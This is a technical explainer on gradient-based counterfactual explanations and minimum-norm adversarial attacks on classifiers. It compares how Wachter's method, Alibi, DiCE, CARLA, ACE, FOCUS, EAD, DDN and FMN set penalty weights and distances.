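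Alibi puts the weight on the distance. Its documentation page, Seldon's *CF*, explains that the best weight varies with the dataset, the input and the target class, so the program searches for it. It first sweeps a broad range, for example from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-10}$, which corresponds to $c$ from 10 to 10 billion. It then bisects to find the largest weight that still meets the tolerance, which corresponds to the smallest successful $c$. The printed formula keeps Wachter and colleagues' maximum over the weight, even though the weight is now on the distance. Without the separate tolerance condition, that maximum is infinite unless the input stays unchanged. The search procedure does not have this problem.

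The loan example suggests why the sweep has to be so broad. At £30,000 the approval probability is about 0.0000003, so the squared loss is almost flat. A weight $c$ of about 210 would put a minimum at £47,900, but gradient descent from £30,000 can't reach the minimum until $c$ exceeds roughly 1.6 million, when the minimum has moved to about £52,500. Alibi records the acceptable inputs it passes during the search and returns the closest, so it can still give an answer below £52,500.

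### Measuring distance in typical deviations

Loan and exam data mix units, so a plain norm would treat a change of one pound like a change of one year. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance from the feature's median across a set of people:

$$\mathrm{MAD}_k = \operatorname{median}_j \big|x_{j,k} - \operatorname{median}_l x_{l,k}\big|, \qquad D(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x'_k - x_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

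For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 200 thousand pounds, the median is 30 and the MAD is 5. The standard deviation is about 69, almost entirely because of the one high income. A raise of £10,000 is therefore 2 units when divided by the MAD but only 0.14 when divided by the standard deviation.

The sum of absolute values is an L1 norm, and minimizing it tends to change few features. Suppose a score has to rise by 1, and changing feature A by one MAD raises it by 1, while changing feature B by one MAD raises it by 0.8. Changing only A gives a distance of 1, and changing only B gives 1.25. Any mixture gives a distance in between, so the minimum changes only A. The squared L2 norm penalizes small changes disproportionately little, so its minimum changes A by 0.61 MADs and B by 0.49.

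Wachter and colleagues also give a statistical reason for using the L1 norm. An applicant may want to check whether the lender holds wrong data about them. If errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with the size of the error, the smallest weighted L1 change is the most probable set of errors that would account for the decision.

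The formula fails for a feature with a MAD of zero. The MAD is zero whenever more than half the people share the same value, as they do for almost any feature coded as 0 or 1. A program needs a separate rule for these features.

### The law-school example

Wachter and colleagues compared distances on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), law-school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. The data code race as 0 for "white" and 1 for "black". A prediction of 0 is the average, and they searched for what would have to change for a student's prediction to be exactly 0.

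The table shows two of the five students. Each entry gives GPA, LSAT and race. The last column gives the closer result of the two runs with race held fixed.

| Distance | Race free to vary | Race held at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Student A: 3.1, 39.0, 0 (predicted 0.17)** | | |
| Unweighted L2 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 |
| Normalised L2 | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 |
| L1 divided by MAD | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
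| **Student B: 3.3, 28.0, 1 (predicted −0.77)** | | |
| Unweighted L2 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| Normalised L2 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| L1 divided by MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

The unweighted distance treats one GPA point like one LSAT point, although GPA has a much smaller range. The search therefore barely changes the LSAT score and gives student B a GPA of 5.3, which is impossible on a four-point scale. Normalising by the standard deviation brings GPA back into a normal range, but the printed formula divides the squared change by the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the result still depends on the units. The weighted L1 distance leaves GPA unchanged, and the explanation for student B gives an LSAT score of 33.5 and a different race.

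Student A's predicted score was already above average, so the counterfactual describes how the student could do worse. This happens because the search required a score of exactly 0. If it had required a score of at least 0, the closest solution would have been the original input.

Fixing race at each permitted value in a separate run avoids meaningless values such as 0.3, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of runs. Ten yes-or-no features would require 1,024 runs.

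When race is restricted to permitted values, student B's counterfactual changes race under all three distances, which is evidence that the prediction depends on race. Wachter and colleagues caution against concluding that race was irrelevant to a prediction because the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, as student A's does.

The results also suggest that the minimisation was inexact. For a student with an LSAT of 18.3 and race coded 0, the search with the weighted L1 distance returned an LSAT of 35.8 and a race of 0.1 when race could vary, and an LSAT of 34.9 when race was held at 0. The first search could have returned the second, closer point too, so it either missed its minimum or stopped at a slightly different score.

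### What a fixed weight loses

Many later programs skip the outer loop and use the same weight for every input. The open-source library rocelib has a method named after Wachter that adds 0.1 times the L1 distance to cross-entropy, which corresponds to $c = 10$. It stops once the target's probability exceeds 0.5 by a small safety margin, or after 30 seconds if that hasn't happened.

Whether this works can depend on the units. In the loan example with income in thousands, cross-entropy initially falls by about 1 per unit and the weighted distance rises by 0.1, so the search reaches £45,000. With the same model and applicant but income in pounds, cross-entropy falls by at most 0.001 per unit while the weighted distance still rises by 0.1, so the search stays near £30,000 however long it runs. Reaching the boundary would take a weight $c$ above 2,000, which an outer loop starting at 10 would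 reach after eight doublings.

After a failure, the code prints "Failed!" and returns the last point it tried, not the original input as its description states. A user who misses the message could mistake that point for an explanation.

Stopping at the first success also makes the result depend on the optimiser's path, and the result may not minimise the distance. In the example with features A and B, Adam starts by moving both at almost the same speed, because it rescales each feature's gradient. Suppose the logit has to rise by 1 and the distance again has a weight of 0.1. The search then crosses the boundary with both features changed by about 0.56 MADs. The total distance of 1.11 is 11% above the minimum, and the explanation includes two features when one would be enough.

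The distance term can be so weak that it hardly matters. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals while training a network, so that the network's counterfactuals become more plausible. Their default weight on the L1 distance is 0.001, or $c = 1{,}000$. The search takes at most 30 steps with a learning rate of 0.25, and stops once the target's probability reaches a threshold, 0.5 on most datasets. Over all 30 steps, the gradient of the distance term can pull each feature back by at most $30 \times 0.25 \times 0.001 = 0.0075$. The changes stay small mainly because the search starts at the original input and stops early.

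A fixed weight is understandable here because the method generates thousands of counterfactuals during training, and an outer loop would multiply the computation. In tests on conventionally trained networks, the search succeeded at least 98% of the time on eight of nine datasets but only 51% of the time on the ninth, which consists of two concentric circles. After counterfactual training, success on a census dataset fell from 99% to 68%. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute such drops to a smaller set of valid solutions and note that longer searches can raise the success rate. Their main search also includes a penalty meant to keep counterfactuals faithful to what the network has learned about the data, so the fixed weight is only one possible cause of the failures.

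### How other libraries set the weight

DiCE, a library that generates several different counterfactuals at once, leaves the user to choose the trade-off between loss and distance. InterpretML's *dice pytorch* defaults to a hinge loss and a distance weight of 0.5, which is equivalent to $c = 2$. A hinge can be exact at a finite weight, but the required weight varies from input to input. InterpretML's guide *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* suggests changing the distance weight and seeing how the results change.

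The mlxtend library's function *create_counterfactual* also takes its weight from the user. Its documentation repeats one example with weights of 0.4, 0.5, 1, 5 and 100 on the loss. A user who wants the smallest successful weight has to run the outer loop by hand.

CARLA, a library for comparing counterfactual methods, has an outer loop that periodically lowers the weight on the distance, which is equivalent to raising $c$. But a user pointed out on GitHub that the weight starts at 0.01 and the program subtracts 0.05 each time. After the first subtraction the weight is −0.04, so the objective rewards moving away from the original input. Dividing the weight by a constant would have kept it positive.

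Two other methods in Alibi use a weight search taken from attacks. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto* sets an initial weight of 10 and allows ten adjustments, with up to 1,000 iterations. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem* has the same kind of search. Both use the name "attack loss term" for the classification loss and include Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter $\kappa$.

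The table converts the settings to a weight on the classification loss. The losses and feature scaling differ, so the same weight can represent different trade-offs.

| Implementation | Weight $c$ | Outer loop | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi, basic method | from 10 | sweep, then bisection | 0.95 |
| rocelib | 10 | none | 0.5 |
| Altmeyer and colleagues | 1,000 | none | 0.5 on most datasets |
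| DiCE | 2 | none | 0.5 |
| mlxtend | user's choice | none | user's choice of target |
| CARLA, as reported | 100, then negative | subtracts from the distance weight | 0.5 |

### An increasing weight without gradients

ACE, Guerrero and Rojas's method for models that output only a label, keeps the increasing weight. It first has the model label a few inputs, usually 30, then fits a Gaussian process classifier as a surrogate. The surrogate estimates the probability of one class at any input and how uncertain that estimate is. ACE uses this probability as the smooth score in its weighted sum.

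In each round, ACE looks for the input with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the weighted sum would fall below the best value so far, given the surrogate's uncertainty. It then gets the model's label for that input, updates the surrogate and raises the weight. Only the labelling step queries the model, so ACE can search the surrogate at length between queries.

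Guerrero and Rojas start the weight at 10, with a growth parameter of 1.5 and a ceiling of $10^{15}$. In their description, ACE multiplies the weight by 1.5 after each round, which would take 80 rounds to reach the ceiling. Their pseudocode differs from this and raises the weight to the power 1.5, so it goes from 10 to 32, 178 and 2,371, and passes the ceiling after seven rounds. The loop in the pseudocode also can't end before the weight reaches the ceiling. But ACE used only 54 to 78 labels per explanation on average, including the initial ones, which is too few for 80 rounds. The experiments must therefore have used the faster growth or stopped earlier.

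At such weights, the distance has almost no influence on the weighted sum. ACE uses the distance again in a final step. It evaluates the surrogate at 8,000 points spread over the input space, keeps those with a probability closest to 0.5, and selects the one nearest to the original input. The increasing weight therefore mainly determines where ACE obtains labels.

For categorical features, ACE replaces Wachter and colleagues' separate runs with branch and bound. It lets a category's code take fractional values, then tries the whole numbers on either side, re-optimising the other features each time. This needs no extra labels. But if the codes have no natural order, the neighbours are arbitrary, so a result of 1.3 leads ACE to try categories 1 and 2 even if category 0 would be better.

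Guerrero and Rojas tested ACE on random forests, where input gradients are of no use. To explain one fixed instance from a diabetes dataset, ACE used 71 labels on average, while Growing Spheres, which samples ever larger shells around the input, used about 28,000. But ACE's counterfactual was about six times as far from the input (34.1 against 5.5). Across the four fixed instances, ACE's distances were roughly 3 to 32 times as large as those of Growing Spheres, though Guerrero and Rojas call the latter "slightly better" on this dataset and on one of software defects.

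Those distances are in the features' original units, whereas ACE's search divides each feature by its standard deviation. In a second test, with 100 different instances per dataset and distances in standard deviations, ACE found closer counterfactuals than Growing Spheres on three of the four datasets with only numerical features. BayCon, which also uses a surrogate model, found closer ones than ACE on all four but needed between 17 and 65 times as many labels. Besides minimising distance, ACE's objective also penalises the total size of the changes, and ACE discards candidates too far from the data.

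## How are other distances and requirements built into the objective?

The weighted sum can take more than two terms. Any distance or requirement with a usable gradient can join it, with a weight of its own:

$$\min_{x'} \; D(x, x') + c \cdot f(x') + \sum_j \lambda_j\, g_j(x')$$

Each $g_j$ is small when $x'$ has some desired property, such as resembling real data. The optimiser stays the same, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

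Each added term $g_j$ needs its own weight $\lambda_j$. A program can search for $c$ because each run either reaches the target class or doesn't, but there is no such test for $\lambda_j$. By the earlier proof for the hinge, with $D + \sum_j \lambda_j g_j$ treated as a single enlarged distance, a successful minimiser is the input in the target class with the smallest enlarged distance, whatever the weights. Each choice of weights therefore correctly solves a slightly different problem, and someone has to choose the weights by deciding which problem to solve.

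### L-infinity: penalising every large change

The L-infinity norm equals the largest change to any single entry, so its gradient is zero for every other entry. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent on this norm gave very poor results. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. In each step, the classification loss raises both changes by 0.01, and the norm lowers only the larger one by 0.02. The changes become 0.49 and 0.50, then return to 0.50 and 0.49, and the search keeps alternating between the two without making progress.

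Their solution was to penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_\delta \; c \cdot f(x + \delta) + \sum_i \big(|\delta_i| - \tau\big)^+$$

Without the absolute value, which the printed formula omits, pixels could darken without penalty. With $\tau = 0.45$, the penalty reduces the changes to both pixels at once. The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. If every change in the solution is below $\tau$, the program multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise it stops. Reaching 0.16, the average result for random targets on MNIST, takes about 17 reductions.

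This objective is zero exactly when the image has the target class and no change exceeds $\tau$, so any such image minimises it at every positive $c$. Each round is therefore an attack with a fixed budget $\tau$, with no distance term to minimise, and lowering $\tau$ between rounds is a search over budgets. With perfect minimisation, the largest change would be at most about 11% larger than necessary, because the attack succeeded at $\tau$ and failed at $0.9\tau$.

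The gain over simpler attacks was small. For random targets, the largest change averaged 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.19 and 0.014 for an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method with a search over its budget. The iterated method produced smaller changes on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets (0.0078 against 0.0092).

### L0: freezing the pixels that matter least

The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by running their L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, they estimate how much each pixel contributed, freeze the least useful one at its original value, and attack again with the rest. They stop when the L2 attack fails.

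The estimate multiplies each pixel's change by its entry in the gradient of the classification loss. Suppose three pixels have changed by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the gradient of the logit margin is −2, −3 and −0.5. The products are −0.8, −0.3 and −0.15, so the program freezes the third pixel, although the second changed less. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but it led to L0 distances about 1.5 times as large. (The printed rule picks the minimum of the signed products, which here would freeze the most useful pixel. The explanation beside it makes clear that the least useful one is meant.)

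The resulting set of pixels is small but not necessarily the smallest, since freezing a different pixel early on might have led to a better set. The attack changed 16 pixels on average for random MNIST targets. An earlier attack, JSMA, which starts with no pixels and adds influential pairs, changed 45 or 56, depending on the version. On ImageNet, where comparing all pairs takes too much computation for JSMA, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 410 of 89,401 pixels on average.

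### L1: the elastic-net attack

The L1 norm also favours changing few entries, and it has a gradient except where an entry is unchanged. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, combined it with the squared L2 norm, a mixture that statisticians call an elastic net:

$$\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \; c \cdot f(x') + \beta\,\|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

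The L1 term pulls every changed pixel back with the same strength, however small the change. Ordinary gradient descent therefore tends to overshoot the original value and hover around it. EAD instead takes a gradient step on the other two terms, which gives a point $z$, and then applies a shrinkage step to each pixel:

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} \min(z_i - \beta,\, 1) & \text{if } z_i - x_i > \beta \\ x_i & \text{if } |z_i - x_i| \le \beta \\ \max(z_i + \beta,\, 0) & \text{if } z_i - x_i < -\beta \end{cases}$$

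With $\beta = 0.05$, four pixels might change as follows:

| Original $x_i$ | After gradient step $z_i$ | After shrinkage $x'_i$ | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The second pixel returns exactly to its original value, and the fourth also meets the upper limit of the valid range.

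Chen and colleagues measured the effect of $\beta$ on MNIST with random targets. The attack succeeded every time:

| $\beta$ | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.40 | 0.85 |

At $\beta = 0.001$, the L1 distance fell by 23% and the L2 distance hardly changed, so Chen and colleagues used this value throughout. On ImageNet, the same value reduced L1 from 232 to 69 compared with Carlini and Wagner's attack, but more than doubled L2, from 0.71 to 1.56. The changes in an ImageNet attack are tiny and spread over some 268,000 values, so a threshold of 0.001 is large relative to them.

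The shrinkage step also gives the L1 term more weight than its coefficient $\beta$ in the objective. In the standard theory, the threshold for a gradient step of size $\alpha$ is $\alpha\beta$, but EAD uses $\beta$. Since $\alpha$ starts at 0.01 and then decreases, the L1 term's effective weight is at least $100\beta$.

This may explain why Chen and colleagues concluded that minimising the elastic net with Adam and the tanh change of variables barely responds to $\beta$. The L1 term has only its nominal weight in that version, so the tanh version may have needed larger values of $\beta$. For the easiest MNIST targets, tanh at $\beta = 0.01$ gave L1, L2 and L-infinity distances of 12.98, 1.380 and 0.389, close to the 12.79, 1.372 and 0.388 that EAD gave at $\beta = 0.0001$.

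### Perceptual distances

Norms treat all pixel values alike, but people notice some colour changes more than others. CIEDE2000 is a formula for the perceived difference between two colours. Rony and colleagues explain that a difference below 1 is generally imperceptible, one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance, and one above 10 means the two are different colours. LPIPS, another perceptual distance, compares two images by the features a neural network computes from them. Both are differentiable enough to replace the norm in a weighted sum, and Rony and colleagues used both in their augmented Lagrangian attack.

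The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that uses CIEDE2000 as the distance, which allows changes with larger norms that remain hard to see. However, the CIEDE2000 formula is complicated and non-convex, so each attack takes more computation. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) therefore uses an older measure, the straight-line distance in the CIELAB colour space.

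An attack that scores better on one distance can score worse on another. In an ImageNet comparison in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022), the colour-based attack PerC-AL changed the images' colours less than Carlini and Wagner's attack did, with a total colour difference of 90.6 against 152.5. But it distorted the images' low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, more than twice as much (1.59 against 0.67).

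### Diversity: several explanations at once

A rejected applicant who can't act on one counterfactual may be able to act on another. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, the paper behind the DiCE library, therefore search for $k$ counterfactuals together:

$$\min_{x'_1, \dots, x'_k} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} f(x'_i) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k} \sum_{i} D(x, x'_i) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + D(x'_i, x'_j)}$$

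For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at $d = 1$ and 0.94 at $d = 3$, so the term mainly discourages near-duplicates.

In one example, a model places a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job in the lower of two income groups. One of DiCE's four counterfactuals is a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate, and another is a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree.

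On four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals had the required class, and on one loan dataset they were up to eleven times as diverse as the baselines'. They were also farther from the original input.

Mothilal and colleagues chose $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ by grid search. They use the same weights for everyone because it seems problematic to give people explanations produced with different settings. This is a reasonable objection to varying the ratio of $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_2$, but a weaker objection to a separate search for $c$, since a hinge gives the same global minimum at every sufficiently large weight.

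The default weights work better on some datasets than on others. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), these weights gave 100% success on two credit datasets but only 68% to 99% on hospital triage data, depending on the configuration. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) retuned them to $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$ for single counterfactuals. The value of $\lambda_2$ makes no difference there, because the determinant is always 1 with one counterfactual.

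The balance between terms also depends on whether losses and distances are summed or averaged over the counterfactuals. DiCE averages them, but *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) gives a version of its objective that sums them without dividing by $k$. With ten counterfactuals, the same $\lambda_2$ then gives diversity a tenth of its original influence relative to the other terms.

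### Plausibility: staying close to real data

The nearest counterfactual may not resemble anything real. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values at more than £500,000 once it has extra bedrooms, although its floor area is still typical of cheaper houses. They start from an elastic net and a classification loss, and consider two further terms:

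$$\gamma\,\|x' - \mathrm{AE}(x')\|_2^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta\,\|\mathrm{ENC}(x') - \mathrm{proto}_j\|_2^2$$

AE is an autoencoder trained on the data, so it reconstructs typical inputs well and unusual ones badly. ENC is its first half, which compresses an input into a short code. The prototype of a class is the average code of the few members of that class nearest to the original input. The class $j$ is the one, other than the original class, with the nearest prototype.

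The autoencoder term requires only that the result look like some real input. In one MNIST example, the search with this term turned a 5 into an image that was classified as a 3 but still looked like a 5. With the prototype term, the search changed more pixels and produced a recognisable 6.

To measure this, Van Looveren and Klaise train one autoencoder on only the new class and another on only the original class, then divide the new-class autoencoder's reconstruction error by the original-class autoencoder's. A ratio below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like its new class than its original one. The table gives averages over 1,500 MNIST counterfactuals for each objective. All the objectives also include the elastic net.

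| Other terms | Seconds | Gradient steps | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Classification loss and autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Classification loss and prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Prototype only | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 |

The prototype helps in both respects, but even the best average ratio is above 1. On breast-cancer data, the prototype lowered the ratio from 2.07 to about 0.9.

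Without a prototype, the program spent most of its time finding a suitable range for $c$. The loss may be part of the reason, because it is a margin between probabilities, like $f_2$, which often stalled in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

The last row has no classification loss. The prototype pulls the input towards another class, and the program only checks the label after each step. This saves many queries when gradients are unavailable, because estimating the gradient of the classification loss numerically takes 1,568 calls per step for an MNIST image. But $\theta$ then replaces $c$ as the weight that determines whether the input crosses the boundary. If the distance is $\delta^2$, the boundary is at 2 and the prototype is at 5, the minimum is at $5\theta/(1+\theta)$, which falls short of the boundary when $\theta$ is below two thirds and overshoots it when $\theta$ is above.

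### Categorical features

Gradient descent needs numbers that can vary continuously, but a job or a type of housing is one of a list. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own value between 0 and 1. A person who rents would be (1, 0, 0) if the categories are renting, owning and living with family. DiCE adds a heavily weighted penalty to make the values sum to 1, which one can write as

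$$\Big(\sum_j x'_j - 1\Big)^2$$

The penalty doesn't force the search to choose a single category, because values such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) also sum to 1 and give a penalty of zero. DiCE therefore selects the category with the largest value at the end, in this case renting. This can change the predicted class, so a program has to check the label again.

Van Looveren and Klaise place the categories on a line instead. They use the model's predictions or the other features to infer how similar two categories are, and put similar categories close together. This produced a sensible order for education levels in a census dataset. The search moves along the line, and the program switches to the nearest category before each call to the classifier. The method avoids ACE's problem with arbitrary category codes.

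### Tree ensembles: making the model differentiable

Sometimes it is the model that lacks a gradient. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is income above £45,000?", so its output is constant between thresholds. Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, replace each question with a smooth function:

$$\mathbb{1}[x > \theta] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sigma (x - \theta)}}$$

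An input then follows every branch to some degree. Each leaf's weight is the product of the values along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted average over its leaves. For an ensemble, a softmax replaces the final vote.

A large $\sigma$ follows the original tree closely but makes the gradient vanish. For an applicant earning £30,000 and a threshold of £45,000, the slope per thousand pounds is about 0.0000003 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.009 at $\sigma = 0.2$. A smaller $\sigma$ gives the search a direction but may put an ensemble's boundary in the wrong place. In the experiments, the approximations agreed with the original models on at least 70% of inputs.

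FOCUS therefore takes the gradient from the approximation but the label from the real model. Its loss is the approximate probability of the original class while the real model predicts that class, and zero otherwise. Because the loss stays above zero until the real model's prediction changes, it is in principle exact at some finite weight. However, the gradient doesn't reflect the sudden drop at the boundary.

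FOCUS found a counterfactual for every test instance in all 42 settings, although Lucic and colleagues had tuned its parameters to do so. Its average distance was significantly smaller than that of Feature Tweaking, an earlier method for tree ensembles, in 20 of 36 settings and larger in 8.

### Balancing several weights

Terms measured on different scales can drown each other out. Return to the loan applicant with an income of £30,000, whom the model approves at £45,000, and suppose that the typical approved applicant earns £60,000. With income $x$ in thousands of pounds, one might minimise

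$$|x - 30| + 2\,(45 - x)^+ + 0.01\,(x - 60)^2$$

where the second term is the hinge on the logit margin and the third rewards plausibility. The next table shows what happens if the same program, with the same weights, receives incomes in pounds.

| | Thousands of pounds | Pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial slope of the distance | 1 | 1 |
| Initial slope of the classification term | 2 | 0.002 |
| Initial slope of the plausibility term | 0.6 | 600 |
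| Income at the minimum | £45,000 | £59,950 |

In pounds, the plausibility term overwhelms the other two, and the explanation asks for almost twice the raise that the applicant needs.

Dividing incomes by their median absolute deviation makes a given weight have the same effect whatever the units. If that deviation is £5,000, the three incomes become 6, 9 and 12 whether the data are in pounds or thousands of pounds. A plausibility weight of 0.01 then gives £45,000, and a weight of 0.2 gives £47,500. Choosing the weight still requires deciding how much extra income a more typical profile is worth.

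Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, balance a classification loss against four weighted terms: distance, the number of changed features, plausibility and diversity. They average or rescale the terms and give each a weight of 0.5. Users can also set a threshold for each term. If the distance, for example, exceeds its threshold $\tau$, the program increases that term:

$$L \;\to\; L\,(1 + \gamma) \quad \text{if } L > \tau$$

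With their choice of $\gamma = 0.1$, this raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.55 while the threshold is missed. It is a stronger preference, not a guarantee. (The pseudocode multiplies by $1 - \gamma$ instead, which would weaken the term.)

The average results met every threshold, but Sanderson and colleagues had chosen the thresholds by a grid search on the test data. On a dataset of obesity levels, the extra penalty lowered the distance score from 0.37 to 0.21, a surprisingly large effect for a 10% change in weight. As printed, the term for the number of changed features has a zero gradient, so it can't affect the optimiser's steps, but it can still affect whether the program restarts the search with random noise and which result it returns.

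### Requirements that should not be traded

A weight suits a preference, such as changing fewer features, but it is a poor way to enforce a rule because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose that an applicant's logit has to rise by 1. Changing age by one typical deviation raises it by 3, and changing savings by one raises it by 0.5. Changing only savings therefore adds 2 units of distance to the objective. Changing only age adds a third of a unit, plus $w/3$ if the program puts a penalty of $w$ on each unit of age. If $w$ is below 5, changing age still gives the lower total, so the resulting explanation requires the applicant to be a different age. This threshold would be different for another applicant.

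Resetting age to its original value after every step is simpler, and GradCFA does this for features that users mark as fixed. Like clipping pixels to their valid range, this is a projection and needs no weight. Clipping can also keep a feature within a range or let it change in only one direction, for instance so that age can only increase. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) mentions an earlier method that uses a hinge penalty for this last rule. The paper's own method collects many points on the decision boundary, discards those that break a rule and returns the nearest remaining one.

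Rules that connect several features are harder to enforce by clipping. For example, a higher degree takes time, so a counterfactual that adds one should also raise the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues check such rules after the search. In a census dataset, more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. Filtering these out wastes the computation used to find them and may leave too few explanations. An augmented Lagrangian can include such rules in the search.

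Fixing a feature also hides the model's dependence on it. Lucic and colleagues argue that people should be able to see that a decision depended on their age, even though they can't change it, because they may want to contest the use of age. Age needs to be free to vary when someone is checking the model for discrimination, but held fixed for an applicant who wants to know what to do next.

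## Can the search for a weight be avoided?

Several newer attacks run a single loop instead of repeating the inner loop at every penalty weight. After each gradient step, they check the current input and adjust a quantity such as the allowed distance, a threshold or the weight itself.

### Controlling the distance directly

The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018, has no distance term and therefore no weight. It keeps a radius $\varepsilon$, the L2 distance from the original at which it will place the next input. Each iteration has four steps:

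1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescale it to a chosen length $\alpha$, and move the input by that amount towards the target class.
2. Multiply $\varepsilon$ by $1 + \gamma$ if the input before the move failed, or by $1 - \gamma$ if it succeeded.
3. Stretch or shrink the total change to length $\varepsilon$.
4. Clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to the 256 levels of an image file.

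At the end, the program returns the closest successful input it has seen.

The gradient affects only the direction of the change, and the record of successes and failures sets its length. Suppose that a change has two components, that it succeeds when the first is at least 2, and that the search has reached (1.5, 1.5). With $\gamma = 0.05$, steps of length 1 and no clipping or rounding, the next iterations are:

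| Iteration | Radius | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.121 | (1.50, 1.50) | fails |
| 1 | 2.227 | (1.91, 1.15) | fails |
| 2 | 2.339 | (2.18, 0.86) | succeeds |
| 3 | 2.222 | (2.15, 0.58) | succeeds |
| 4 | 2.111 | (2.08, 0.38) | succeeds |
| 5 | 2.005 | (1.99, 0.25) | fails |

The change turns towards (2, 0), the nearest successful point. Once it points that way, the gradient is parallel to it, so further steps don't alter its direction and only the radius varies.

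From then on the radius stays close to the boundary, because every failure raises it and every success lowers it. In this example it can't leave the range from 1.9 to 2.1. A success followed by a failure multiplies it by

$$(1 - \gamma)(1 + \gamma) = 1 - \gamma^2$$

which is a reduction of 0.25% when $\gamma = 0.05$. If the direction is right from the beginning and the radius starts at 1, the first success comes at 2.079 in iteration 15. By iteration 45, the successful radius has come down to 2.002. The radius then fails twice in a row and jumps back to 2.097, so with a constant $\gamma$ it never fully settles.

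Rony and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that the search radius could shrink to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, which is one level in one pixel. Starting from a radius of 1 and shrinking it at each of 100 iterations, this requires $\gamma \approx 0.05$. They reduced the step length from 1 to 0.01 over the run and used the same settings in all their attack comparisons. On MNIST, 100 iterations gave a mean distance within 5% of what Carlini and Wagner's attack reached with about 54,000 gradient evaluations.

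### Extending the idea to other norms

DDN works only for the L2 norm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) explains that scaling every change to an exact length causes problems with other norms, especially sparse ones, because it stops the search from exploring nearby inputs. The paper's fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) instead treats $\varepsilon$ as an upper limit. It leaves changes within the limit as they are and moves larger ones to the nearest permitted point. For the L0 distance, this means keeping the $\varepsilon$ largest entries of the change and setting the others to zero.

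FMN also estimates its first radius. If the logit margin is $m$ and the current change is $\delta$, the estimate is

$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_q}$$

where $q$ is 2 for the L2 norm, infinity for L1 and 1 for L-infinity. The fraction is the distance to the boundary if the margin is linear. Suppose that the margin is 10 at the original input and its gradient has two entries, of size 3 and 4. The estimated L2 distance is $10/5 = 2$. The L1 distance is $10/4 = 2.5$, because the cheapest change uses only the steeper entry. The L-infinity distance is $10/7 \approx 1.43$, because both entries can change together.

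After the first success, FMN multiplies the radius by $1 \pm \gamma$ as DDN does, but when it reduces the radius, it also caps it at the smallest successful distance so far. It gradually lowers $\gamma$ to 0.0001, which reduces the jumps in the radius that persist in DDN. FMN uses the logit margin as its loss instead of cross-entropy.

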